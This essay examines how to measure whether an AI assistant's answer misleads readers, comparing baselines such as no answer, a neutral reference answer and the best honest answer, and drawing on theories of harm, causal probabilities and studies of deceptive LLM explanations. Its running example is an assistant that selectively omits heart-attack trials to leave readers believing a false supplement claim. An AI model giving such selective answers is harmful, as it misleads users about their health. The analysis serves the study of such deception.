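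Even with a well-chosen control group, researchers measure the effect of having a chatbot rather than the effect of any one answer. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They would probably have very different conversations. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't control what the chatbot tells each person, so the average effect can be near zero even when some answers were misleading and some readers were misled.

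### A falsehood with a backup

Suppose now that we know what would have happened without the answer. The assistant tells a reader outright that the supplement prevents heart attacks, and she believes it. If the assistant had not answered, she would have opened the first search result, a seller's page making the same claim, and believed that. This is a case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

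The assistant's defender can use the *but-for test*, which asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the supposed cause:

1. The answer gave her the false belief only if she would not have held it without the answer.
2. Without the answer, she would have read the seller's page and held the same belief.
3. So the answer did not give her the false belief.

Step 2 is true because we built the case that way, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, and there is good reason to. If the assistant's answer didn't give her the belief, nothing did, since she never opened the seller's page. Yet she plainly picked it up from something she read. Suppose also that two assistants repeat the same falsehood, and each one's users would otherwise have asked the other. Under the but-for test, neither assistant gave its users the false belief. The more widely a falsehood circulates,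 the fewer speakers can be blamed for it under the test.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, tries to solve this problem for theories of harm. His main example is a standard one in which Bobby Knight, furious at a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management, and if he hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the choking left Phil better off. But Phil can reply that Knight could have just left him alone. On Immerman's account, you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing.

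This deals well with one excuse a company might offer for the selective supplement answer, which is that the assistant's previous version was worse. Suppose the previous version would have claimed outright that the supplement works, leaving 90% of readers convinced, so the new answer looks 25 points better. Both answers are the company's own, just as both attacks would have been Knight's, so on Immerman's view we should compare the new one with silence. The baseline is then the 70% again, or the 40% in the country with the good health page.

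It doesn't help with the seller's page, because that backup belongs to someone else. Immerman accepts this kind of result. If you pull a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver and dislocate her shoulder, you haven't harmed her, all things considered, because she would have died if you had done nothing. In a harder case he considers, two rival gangsters have orders to kill the same politician, and one shoots him knowing that the other will do it otherwise. On Immerman's account, the shooting doesn't harm the politician. He admits that this may look wrong, but replies that the ordinary but-for comparison leads to the same conclusion. He also finds it hard to see how the gangster differs, in harm rather than blame, from a rescuer who pushes someone out of the way of one car and accidentally into the path of another. By his account, the assistant that repeated the seller's claim didn't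 harm the reader either.

*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg 2025) includes a case that separates "had it not given *that* answer" from "had it given no answer". Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. Otherwise, Knight would have given him correct directions. But if Knight had done nothing, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. An assistant that gives a false answer is in Knight's position if it would otherwise have told the truth, but its silence would have sent the reader to the seller. The assistant is now responsible under the but-for test, but still not under Immerman's account. Johansson and Risberg side with the but-for test, though they concede that Immerman's verdict is defensible because Phil was already on his way to the brother.

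### Several statements in one answer

Their main objection is that people often do more than one thing at a time. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. He would still have kicked Brian if he hadn't sung, but if he had done nothing to Brian, Brian would have avoided the kick and been better off. Immerman's account therefore implies that the *singing* harmed Brian, which is absurd. In the reverse case, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard and sings so well that the pleasure outweighs the pain. Brianna is better off than if Alexandra had done nothing, so the account implies that the kick was harmless.

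Most AI answers contain several statements, so comparing a whole answer with no answer can misjudge individual statements. Suppose a reply falsely claims that a supplement prevents heart attacks and correctly warns that it is dangerous with a common blood thinner. The false claim adds 10 points of belief error on one question, and the warning removes 30 on another. If we count the two questions equally, readers are 20 points better off than with no answer, so the false claim is counted as harmless. If the false claim added 30 points and the warning removed 10, the correct warning would be counted as misleading.

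Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs. One is to judge only the total effect of everything the person did. They regard this as a retreat, since a theory of harm should let us identify which actions are harmful. This matters less for AI answers, because we often want to judge the whole reply, and the −5 was already a figure for a whole reply. But it does let a developer offset a lie with enough useful facts.

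Another repair is to imagine that Alexander doesn't sing and does nothing in its place. Whether he would still kick then depends on what he wants. Johansson and Risberg suppose that he only wants to show off his multitasking, so he wouldn't kick without singing, and the singing counts as harmful again. The same difficulty arises with an assistant that either gives a complete answer or refuses, because we can't remove one sentence and assume that the others would stay.

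We could also compare each action, taken alone, with doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg object with an example of two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. Someone who injects both has done no harm, yet under this comparison each injection counts as harmful. The same problem arises with the best honest supplement answer, which includes both the cholesterol result and the heart-attack trials and leaves 15% of readers believing the false claim. The cholesterol result alone leaves 65% believing it. If readers' own search would have left 40% believing it, the cholesterol sentence counts as misleading even inside the honest answer, where the next sentence prevents the mistake.

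### The belief she actually formed

Another reply to the preemption argument is that the assistant's answer, not the seller's page, actually produced the reader's belief. She formed it while reading the answer, and if asked why she believed it, she could say that the assistant told her. Had the assistant been silent, she would have formed a belief with the same content, but later, from the seller's page and for another reason.

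In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg defend a related view, on which an event harms someone if it adversely affects her well-being. They point out that a stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if some other event would have done at least as much damage had the crash not happened. They don't define "adversely affects", which they think we understand well enough already.

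The route by which a reader came to her belief matters in practice. If the assistant later corrects itself, she may give up the belief, whereas a correction on the seller's page would never reach her. A record of the conversation can also provide evidence of how one particular reader came to her belief, but no experiment can provide evidence of what that reader would have believed otherwise.

But we can't tell from the route whether the reader is worse off, or by how much. The route is also harder to use with the original, selective answer than with an outright lie. Readers of that answer made the inference from cholesterol to heart attacks themselves, and the trials the assistant left out aren't a step on the route. To explain why leaving them out mattered, we have to say what readers would have believed had the assistant mentioned them, which is another comparison.

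Combining the two ideas gives the wrong result in some cases. On the combined test, an answer misled the reader if it put her in a state of belief and she would have been closer to the truth had she not been in that state. Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample to the equivalent view of harm. A hundred fans queue to cure Batman's disease. The first ninety-nine have identical pills, and the last has one that also tastes of strawberries, which would leave him slightly better off. The first fan cures him. For Batman not to have ended up in exactly that state of health, all ninety-nine would have had to withhold their pills, and he would have got the strawberry one. The combined view therefore implies that the first fan harmed him. Likewise, if ninety-nine good sources would each leave a reader with a credence of 0.10 in a false claim and a hundredth would leave her at 0.05, the combined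 test implies that the first good source misled her.

### Two sources that are each enough

In preemption, the backup never reaches the reader. Now suppose that she has the assistant's answer and the seller's page open side by side. Both make the false claim, and either would have convinced her. This is *overdetermination*. With some invented credences:

| What the reader sees | Her credence in the false claim |
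|---|---|
| The answer and the page | 0.9 |
| Only the answer | 0.9 |
| Only the page | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.3 |

Take away either source and nothing changes, so each has an effect of zero. Take away both and her credence falls by 0.6. Looking at the route helps somewhat, since both sources did reach her and we can say that both contributed. (If she read one first and it had already convinced her completely, this is preemption again.)

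Immerman discusses a similar case in which one gangster gives a witness a toxin that knocks him out and would later kill him in agony, and a partner then stabs him to death. Each act leaves the witness better off than the other alone would have, because he dies without pain. To solve this, Immerman asks what would have happened if neither gangster had acted. The witness would have lived, so the two acts together harmed him. Immerman leaves open whether each act was harmful in itself and how to divide the harm between them. For the reader with two sources, the same approach gives a joint effect of 0.6 but doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to the assistant.

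It also doesn't specify how large the group should be. If ten other sites make the same claim, removing only the assistant and one seller changes nothing, because the reader will find the next site. If we remove every source that makes the claim, we are comparing her belief with what she would believe if nobody sold the supplement with false promises. That may be the right comparison for judging the sellers and the assistant together, but no reader could have reached that situation by closing the assistant and searching for herself.

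## Comparing with a neutral reference answer

The no-answer figure changes whenever the web changes, even if the assistant's answer stays the same. We can avoid this by giving the comparison group a *reference answer*, which is a fixed, neutral answer to the readers' question. In the supplement case, 45% of readers believe the false claim after reading the reference answer, compared with 65% after reading the assistant's answer. By this baseline, the assistant's answer increased false belief by 20 percentage points.

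For example, suppose the reference answer reads, "Trials have tested this supplement's effects on cholesterol and on heart attacks. The cholesterol results were more favourable." Both sentences are true and neither promotes the product, but they are vague enough that a hopeful reader can stay hopeful.

### Texts that can serve as the reference

That passage is a fixed summary of sources. Researchers could use other texts instead, and the verdict would change again. In the table below, only the 45% comes from the original example, and the other figures were invented for this table.

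| Reference | Readers who believe the false claim after reading it | Difference from the actual 65% |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict ("No, it doesn't") | 30% | +35 points |
| A fixed summary of sources | 45% | +20 points |
| Another AI system's answer | 60% | +5 points |
| The assistant's own answer plus a sentence on the heart-attack trials | 20% | +45 points |

A bare verdict contains no evidence or explanation. Comparing it with a full answer shows what the explanation adds, provided both give the same verdict. The assistant's reply gives no verdict, so the +35 combines the effects of the missing "no" and the selective evidence.

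Another system's answer is the easiest reference to get, since anyone can put the same question to a rival product. But the comparison misses errors that both systems make. If the rival also quotes the cholesterol trial and leaves out the others, both answers mislead readers about equally, and the comparison shows almost no difference. The reference also changes when the rival company updates its model, unless the researchers saved a copy.

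The last row uses an *edited copy*, which is the answer with one change, such as cutting a phrase or restoring a fact it left out. This copy does slightly worse than the best honest answer (20% versus 15%) because it mentions the heart-attack trials only at the end.

Two texts written separately differ in length, order, tone and content, and any of these could explain why readers of one end up more mistaken. Comparing an AI answer with a neutral reference answer is still fine for judging the answer as a whole, but to find out the effect of a particular phrase or omission, we need the edited copy.

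### "The answer rather than what?"

Holland's remark that a cause has its effect relative to another cause has a counterpart in philosophy called *contrastive causation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes three ways of adding alternatives to the usual claim that one thing causes another. Some philosophers add an alternative to the effect (*c* causes *e* rather than *e\**), some add one to the cause (*c* rather than *c\** causes *e*), and Jonathan Schaffer adds both.

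This wording settles cases that otherwise seem unclear. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, points out that it seems right to say that Socrates came to harm by sipping hemlock rather than wine, but wrong to say that he came to harm by sipping the hemlock rather than guzzling it, even though the sip is the same in both cases.

His longer example, taken from earlier work on causation, involves two assassins, a captain and an assistant. The captain shouts "fire!", the assistant shoots, and the victim, who heard the shout, ducks and survives. Whether the shout saved her depends on what it is compared with. In one version, a surging crowd would have carried her to safety if the captain had kept quiet, so the shout didn't save her compared with silence. In another, the captain would otherwise have given the order by raising a finger, and the shout did save her compared with that silent signal.

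Silence corresponds to the no-answer baseline. The raised finger is more like an edited copy, because the captain gives the same order, only in a different way.

In the supplement case, the answer raised false belief compared with the neutral summary but lowered it compared with silence. Northcott holds that whether someone was harmed is an objective matter once we specify the contrast, and that there is no fact of the matter without one. I think this is right about causation, but it doesn't help two people who want to use different contrasts.

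Choosing the alternative to the effect takes the same care. *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) argues that courts already require one, because they compare the plaintiff's loss with a specific outcome that would have been better for the plaintiff. In the supplement case, the better outcome is that the reader doesn't believe the claim. Someone who used credences might choose a different outcome, such as the reader believing it less firmly.

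### Changing one thing

In a negligence case, as Robertson (2009) describes it, the court imagines the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, "changing nothing else", and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened. An AI answer can be compared with an edited copy made in the same way. If the answer's fault was leaving out the trials, the editor adds them and leaves every other word alone.

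Changing nothing else is hard because the copy with the extra sentence is also longer, and readers may trust a longer answer more, or skim it. Researchers can check for an effect of length by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another copy.

Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, gives the example of a speeding driver who is normally liable only if the accident would not have happened at the speed limit. That can be difficult to prove, which may make the law less effective at discouraging negligence. Shavell proposes asking whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all, which is usually an easier test for the injured party to meet. For the supplement answer, this test is harder to meet. More readers would have believed the claim if they had received no answer, so the assistant passes, whereas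 comparing its answer with the edited copy counts 45 points against it.

Omissions are also a problem for edited copies, because every answer leaves out almost everything. The assistant didn't mention the heart-attack trials, but it also didn't mention the supplement's price or the colour of the pills. In Northcott's version of this problem, he asks a friend to water his plants, the friend forgets, and the plants die. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but we blame the friend because we expected him to do it. Northcott thinks such norms help determine which contrast we have in mind.

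An editor's choice of which sentence to restore also depends on a view about what an answer on heart attacks should contain, such as the trials rather than the price. Whether restoring that sentence changes what readers believe is still a matter of fact. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, argues that what counts as a factual cause in court is partly a legal question, and an edited copy shows how a factual comparison can depend on a judgment about what should have been done.

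The effects of separate edits also don't always add up. Suppose a longer version of the assistant's answer adds the true remark that high cholesterol raises the risk of heart attacks, and 72% of its readers end up believing the false claim, compared with 65% for the original. The remark then accounts for 7 points. If both versions also included the heart-attack trials, 20% of readers would believe the false claim after the shorter one and perhaps 21% after the longer one, so the same remark would account for only about 1 point. A developer who wants to know whether a phrase is misleading therefore has to test it in the answer where it will appear.

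### An experiment with several references

One experiment from the MIT Media Lab includes several of these comparisons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States to each rate 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating a headline, each participant saw feedback from an AI system and could revise the rating.

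Chance decided whether a participant got bare labels ("This is false") or labels with an explanation ("This is false because…"). The explanations came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had prompted to argue for either verdict. Every participant saw some correct feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called false headlines true and true headlines false. Adding up the coefficients of the paper's main regression gives the average ratings after feedback:

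| Feedback | Average belief in false headlines | Average belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A deceptive explanation of a false headline raised participants' belief by 1.03 points compared with an honest explanation, but by only 0.25 compared with the same wrong label and no explanation. Both comparisons are sound, but the first measures the effect of the whole feedback, while the second isolates the explanation, because the bare label is in effect an edited copy of the feedback with everything after "because" removed. By this measure, most of the increase in belief came from the wrong label.

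The paper gives 0.32 as the amount the deceptive explanation adds. This is an *interaction term*, which measures how much more an explanation raises belief when the label is wrong than when it is right. For false headlines, explanations lowered belief by 0.07 when the label was right and raised it by 0.25 when the label was wrong, a difference of 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports a further fall of 0.72, which is also an interaction term, but adding an explanation to a wrong label lowered belief by only 0.25. A reader who mistook the 0.72 for that drop would overestimate the explanations' damage nearly threefold.

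Something similar happens when the baseline is what people believed before the feedback. Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than before any feedback. They then break this result down by true and false headlines, and give 1.03 as the rise for false ones. But 1.03 is the difference between deceptive and honest explanations in their regression, so they have switched the baseline from prior beliefs to honest explanations without saying so.

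They also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They measured persuasion by how far a rating moved from its starting point, in either direction, and deceptive explanations moved ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more and ratings of true headlines by 0.40 points more. This comparison uses two baselines, because the researchers measure each movement from the prior belief and then compare the movements with each other. It probably overstates the advantage of deceptive explanations, because someone who already rates a false headline near 1 can't move much further when an honest explanation agrees with her, but a deceptive one could move her rating across most of the scale.

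MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a short account of the study for general readers, reports that people believe false information more than they do "without AI". However, every group in the experiment received AI feedback. "Without AI" refers to the ratings the same participants gave just before the feedback, and they had no chance to look anything up.

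A second group of 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines, and the explanations made almost no difference. Average belief in false statements was 3.48 after a wrong label alone and 3.47 after a wrong label with a deceptive explanation. Belief was 1.20 points higher after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, a larger gap than for headlines. A researcher who used only honest explanations as the reference would have concluded that deceptive explanations are even more dangerous for trivia, although the wrong labels alone raised belief just as much.

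Mixing honest and deceptive feedback also has a drawback. A participant who noticed the system make an obvious mistake may have trusted its later honest explanations less. If so, the honest feedback was a weaker reference than the same words from a reliable system would have been.

The study also found that deceptive explanations of false headlines convinced people less when the reasoning was invalid, meaning that the verdict didn't follow from the explanation even if the explanation was true. Danry and colleagues suggest that teaching people logic might therefore protect them. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones concerned different headlines, and some headlines may have been harder to believe. An edited copy that kept the headline and the explanation but broke the link between them would show whether the invalid reasoning or the headline made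 the difference.

### From the group to a single reader

The 20-point difference describes readers as a group. An individual reader might complain that the assistant's answer gave her the false belief. We can't observe what she would have believed after reading the neutral summary, but the group figures put limits on how likely her complaint is to be true.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives these limits for the *probability of necessity*. Here, that is the chance that a reader who read the answer and now believes the claim would not have believed it under the baseline.

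Out of a hundred readers, 65 believe the claim after the answer. At the 45% baseline, 45 would believe it after the neutral summary and 55 would not. If all 45 are among the 65, the other 20 believe the claim only because they read the answer rather than the summary. They make up 20/65 of the believers, or about 0.31. If instead all 55 who would not believe it after the summary are among the 65, the share is 55/65, or about 0.85. The probability that the complaint is true could be anywhere between these two values.

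In general, with *a* for the share who believe the claim after the answer and *b* for the share who would believe it under the baseline:

*lower limit = (a − b) / a, or 0 if b is larger than a*

*upper limit = the smaller of a and (1 − b), divided by a*

| Baseline | Share who would believe the claim | Probability that this reader would not have |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 70% | 0 to 0.46 |
| Reference answer | 45% | 0.31 to 0.85 |
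| Honest answer | 15% | 0.77 to 1 |

The limits for the no-answer baseline match the possibilities behind the −5 in the first section, where the answer might have convinced nobody or as many as 30 of every hundred readers (30/65 is 0.46). The prior baseline needs no such limits, because a survey can record the same reader's belief before and after reading the answer.

Civil courts often ask whether a claim is more probable than not. By that standard, the reader's complaint succeeds if the AI's answer is compared with the honest answer, and fails if it is compared with no answer. If it is compared with the neutral summary, the data don't settle the question, because the range of possible probabilities includes 0.5. Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often used a simpler rule, which requires the outcome to be more than twice as common with the suspected cause as without it. Here the ratio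 is 65/45, or about 1.4, so her complaint would fail. They call this rule conservative. A ratio above 2 guarantees a probability above 0.5, but the probability can also be above 0.5 when the ratio is lower, and in her case it could be as high as 0.85.

The probability equals the lower limit, 0.31, if we assume that everyone who would believe the false claim after reading the summary would also believe it after reading the answer. This assumption, called *monotonicity*, is plausible for many poisons, but a suspicious reader might notice that the assistant dodged her question about heart attacks and reject the claim for that reason. Monotonicity must be false when the answer is compared with no answer, because the answer lowered the total number of believers, which means it steered at least five in every hundred readers away from the claim. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial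 Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can also narrow the range. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the method beyond two treatments, so a study can use it to compare several answers at once.

All the ranges in the table assume that chance decided which readers got the answer and which got the alternative. Tian and Pearl show how much this matters with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. For someone who died after being randomly assigned the drug, the probability that she would have lived without it could be anything from 0.125 to 1. But Mr. A chose the drug himself, so the trial alone sets no limits on the probability in his case. Among people who decided for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users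 and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures gives a probability of exactly 1. Patients who would have died anyway had avoided the drug, so it must have caused the death of anyone who chose it and died.

People who choose to ask an assistant about a supplement may also differ from people a researcher assigns to read its answer. The ranges apply to a reader in the experiment, so a company or court would need data on ordinary users before applying them to a customer.

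The probability of necessity is still a but-for test, only a probabilistic one, so it gives the same awkward results in preemption cases if the baseline includes the seller's page. The neutral summary avoids this problem because the seller's page isn't part of the comparison.

### Who decides what is neutral

Different writers could each call their reference answer neutral, yet leave very different numbers of readers believing the claim. The summary behind our 45% mentions cholesterol twice and heart attacks once, and puts cholesterol first. Another writer might give each trial equal space, and heart attacks would then take up most of the text because more trials studied them. A third might cover each kind of web page in proportion to how common it is, and produce something close to an advertisement.

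Northcott's earlier paper *Causation and contrast classes* suggests that we have to specify the text of the neutral answer we are comparing with. He allows a cause to have a class of alternatives, but argues that causation is well defined only when all of them, or none of them, are suitably related to the alternative outcomes. If some neutral answers would leave 45% of readers believing the claim and others 70%, then "the answer rather than a neutral one misled them" has no definite truth value.

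Even a very short text carries implications. The labels in the MIT experiment gave no reasons, yet belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher after a wrong label than after a correct one. The neutral summary's phrase "more favourable" may lead some readers to believe, falsely, that the heart-attack results were also favourable, only less so. The subtraction then reduces the amount of false belief attributed to the assistant.

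Researchers can use the model's own answer to a neutral prompt as the reference. They ask the question plainly, ask it again with some pressure or incentive to mislead, and treat the plain reply as the honest one. *JANUS* used a neutral summary from the same model similarly, but only to judge how slanted the wording was. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) object to using this method to detect deception. They criticise the DeceptionBench test for treating replies to neutral prompts as the truth, because a model may deceive without being prompted to.

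Their example is a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. If a model answers "Intel", then switches to "AMD" when the user claims to be a loyal AMD customer, the difference shows that the user's claim affected the answer. But if it answers "AMD" both times, the difference is zero, though both answers are wrong. The difference would also be zero in the supplement example if the assistant left out the heart-attack trials however anyone phrased the question.

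Wu and colleagues avoid relying on a model's own reply by using puzzles with a mathematical answer. The model reads a list of who can contact whom and has to work out whether one named person can reach another through the chain. The first of their two scores compares the model's accuracy when the right answer is "connected" with its accuracy when the right answer is "not connected", since a gap between the two accuracies would suggest a hidden preference. The second score measures how often the model gets a long puzzle wrong while correctly answering a simpler question about the same chain. For most of the 16 models they tested, both scores rose together as the puzzles got harder, and larger models didn't always do better.

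They accept that neither score alone proves deception, since a mistaken model can have a consistent preference and a confused one can fail the long puzzle by guessing. They think that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception, but a model could also score high on both without meaning to deceive. If it lost track of long chains and then assumed they were complete, it would get short puzzles right and long ones wrong in a consistent direction. Their warning about reference answers still holds, because a plain reply that is wrong in a consistent direction is a bad reference whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

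One answer is that a reference needn't be neutral, as long as it is public and constant. We measure mountains from sea level without believing that land should be at sea level. If one assistant leaves 65% of readers believing the claim and another leaves 50%, the second is 15 points better whether the reference figure is 45% or 30%, because the same figure is subtracted from both. Publishing the reference text also lets critics read it and object to it, which they can't do if a company measures its product against a private standard.

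I find this convincing for ranking assistants or following one assistant over time. It doesn't work for the claim that an answer misled people, because that depends on whether the difference is above zero. Both assistants misled their readers if the reference is at 45%, but only the first did if it is at 60%. The probability of necessity also changes with the reference, so the reader who complained has good reason to care which text the company picked.

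The effect of the same reference text on readers' beliefs can also change over time. After a week of news coverage about the heart-attack trials, the same two sentences might leave 35% of readers believing the claim instead of 45%. Researchers therefore have to show the reference to a new group each time they test an answer, and randomly assign readers to either the answer or the reference.

Each question needs its own reference, so the work of writing them grows with the number of questions. A health agency could write and defend one paragraph about one supplement. A developer who wanted to score an assistant on a million different questions would almost certainly have a language model write the references. Somebody would then have to check at least a sample of them against the sources, looking especially for facts that both the assistant and the reference leave out, because comparing the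 two answers can't detect those.

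## Comparing with the best honest answer

The honest-answer baseline compares the assistant's answer with the best one it could honestly have given, so it can reveal an omission even when a reference answer leaves out the same information. The *shortfall* is the belief error after the assistant's answer minus the belief error under the honest-answer baseline. In the supplement case, it is 65 − 15, or 50 points.

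### Lying, deception and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) bases its definition of deception on a similar comparison. In the paper, a sender who knows the true state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who forms beliefs about the state and then makes a decision.

Lying depends only on what the words mean. A message with an accepted meaning picks out a set of possible states. It is true if the true state is in that set, a lie if it isn't, and the *whole truth* if the true state is the set's only member. The assistant's reply about cholesterol is consistent both with the supplement preventing heart attacks and with it not preventing them, so the reply is true but not the whole truth.

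A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent a different one that she expected would leave the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A sender who misjudges her audience can therefore mislead people without deceiving them.

Damage is the same comparison applied to decisions:

*a message is damaging if: receiver's payoff after this message < receiver's payoff after some other available message*

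Sobel evaluates both payoffs in the true state and holds everything else the sender does fixed. Suppose a reader will buy the supplement if her credence that it prevents heart attacks is above 0.5. The selective answer leaves her at 0.65 and the honest one would have left her at 0.15, so the selective answer deceived her and damaged her by the cost of the pills. If the pills are so expensive that she would buy them only above 0.8, the selective answer deceived her without damaging her.

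Sobel considers and rejects the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline. Suppose a reader's credence rises from 0.6 to 0.7 whatever the assistant replies, because the topic reminds her of an advertisement. Every possible reply then misleads her under the prior baseline, including the best one, but none deceives her under Sobel's definition. Under that definition, a sender with a finite number of messages always has at least one that isn't deceptive. The choice of baseline also matters for partial disclosure, which can leave a reader better informed than before and still be deceptive by Sobel's definition, because full disclosure would have informed her more.

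The one difference between his definition and the honest-answer baseline is that the other available message doesn't have to be honest. Suppose the assistant could falsely claim that the supplement *causes* heart attacks, and only 5% of readers would then believe that it prevents them. If we score only that belief, the lie does better than the best honest answer, so the honest answer counts as deceptive under his definition. The honest-answer baseline excludes the lie. Sobel's model can also handle the lie if "causes heart attacks" is on the list of possible states, because the lie then makes a different false state more probable.

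### Which beliefs are closer to the truth

Beliefs are easy to rank by accuracy when there are only two possibilities. Either the supplement prevents heart attacks or it doesn't, so the less confident a reader is in the false claim, the closer she is to the truth.

With more states, Sobel's definition amounts to comparing odds. Message *m* is deceptive if some other message *n* would have given the truth at least as good odds against every false possibility, and better odds against at least one. His equation is:

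*beliefs after m = p × beliefs after n + (1 − p) × ρ*

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no probability, and the beliefs after *n* must give the truth some probability. The beliefs after *m* are the beliefs after *n* mixed with completely false ones.

The three possibilities from the cup-game comparison show how this works. In fact the supplement only lowers cholesterol. Suppose one reader would end up with these credences after three different answers:

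| Answer mentions | Does nothing | Only lowers cholesterol (true) | Also prevents heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cholesterol trial | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The heart-attack trials | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After the cholesterol answer, the odds of the truth against "also prevents heart attacks" are 1 to 1. The full answer would have made them 9 to 1, so the cholesterol answer is deceptive. (The reader's beliefs after the cholesterol answer are a mixture of five-ninths the beliefs after the full answer and four-ninths certainty that the supplement prevents heart attacks.) The answer about heart-attack trials is also deceptive, because the full answer would have given the truth better odds against both false possibilities.

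But we can't rank the two partial answers against each other. The heart-attack answer does more to prevent the belief "also prevents heart attacks" but less to prevent the belief "does nothing", which the cholesterol answer rules out. An answer can therefore be worse than the best one even when it can't be ranked against some third answer.

Sobel worries that this definition counts "too much" as deception, because beliefs can improve on a given imperfect set in so many ways. He also defines *strong deception*, which requires the better message to shrink the probability of every false state in the same proportion. Such a message would be at least as good for any receiver, however they wanted to use the information, but it will rarely exist when there are three or more states.

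In later slides of *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) matches different orderings of beliefs to different kinds of decision. If a reader is only deciding whether to buy, the relevant quantity is the total probability she gives to states in which buying is worthwhile. Someone who wants to prevent a heart attack is worse off after the cholesterol answer, because she gives those states a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Someone who only wants lower cholesterol is better off, because the supplement does lower cholesterol and she gives that a probability of 1 instead of 0.7.

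This helps with choosing which possibilities to score, a problem that came up with the prior baseline. The supplement readers asked about heart attacks, so we should score their belief about heart attacks unless we know they had another decision in mind.

### Why the best answer leaves 15% and not zero

Some readers will believe in the supplement whatever the assistant tells them. If a receiver's beliefs are the same after every message, Sobel's definition implies that no message deceives him, because no other message would have left him better informed. Sobel considers this implication essential to any notion of deception. The receiver may be badly wrong, but the sender isn't responsible for it.

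Subtracting the 15% therefore removes the readers the assistant couldn't have helped. If they would believe the claim after any possible answer, they are also among the 65% who believed it after the actual one. The selective answer then misled exactly 50 of every 100 readers, the lowest number the group percentages allow.

However, the head count misses smaller changes in credence, so some of the 15% may be open to persuasion. The honest answer might have made them less sure, in which case the selective answer deceived them too.

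The 15% also depends on how much readers trust the assistant. Suppose it has made so many mistakes that most readers ignore it, and its best honest answer would leave 50% believing the claim. If the selective answer still leaves 65% believing it, the shortfall is only 15 points. An assistant that nobody listened to would have no shortfall. This correctly measures how many people an answer misled, but a company shouldn't get credit for honesty just because its product has lost readers' trust.

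### Best by what standard

The sender in Sobel's basic model knows the true state and has a message for every set of states. A real assistant may not know the whole truth and may have only a sentence or two to answer in, so "the best answer" can mean several things. In the table below, the 15% comes from the original example, and the 10% and 25% are new invented figures.

| Standard | Readers who believe the false claim | Difference from the actual 65% |
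|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0% | +65 points |
| The best answer from a competent source | 10% | +55 points |
| The best answer from what the assistant knows | 15% | +50 points |
| The same, in one sentence | 25% | +40 points |

The honest-answer baseline uses only the information the assistant has, whereas the competent source might be a pharmacist who has read an additional trial.

The difference between the assistant's knowledge and the pharmacist's can be much larger. Suppose the assistant searched badly and never found the heart-attack trials. Its best honest reply would report the cholesterol result and add that it found nothing on heart attacks, which might leave 40% of readers believing the claim. The share who believe it after the assistant's actual reply is then 25 points higher than after its best honest reply, and 55 points higher than after the pharmacist's. The 30-point difference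 between those two figures comes from the assistant's ignorance.

A hospital choosing an assistant should care about all 55, since patients are just as mistaken either way. Only the 25 are relevant to an accusation of dishonesty. But a developer judged only on what its assistant knew could improve its score by building one that searched less, which is a reason to report both numbers.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put the speaker's own view into the measure. In their model, the sender has imperfect information about the state, and pays a *deception cost* that grows with the squared gap between the receiver's belief and the sender's own expectation. For a yes-or-no claim, an expectation is simply a credence. Suppose a sender has a credence of 0.30 that the supplement prevents heart attacks:

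| Reader's credence after the answer | Squared gap from the sender's 0.30 | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |

A sender who leaves the reader at 0.30 has given the reader the same belief she holds. By this measure she has not deceived the reader, though the reader's belief still has an error of 0.30. The same is true of an assistant that accurately reports an honest but unlucky trial and brings the reader to its own view.

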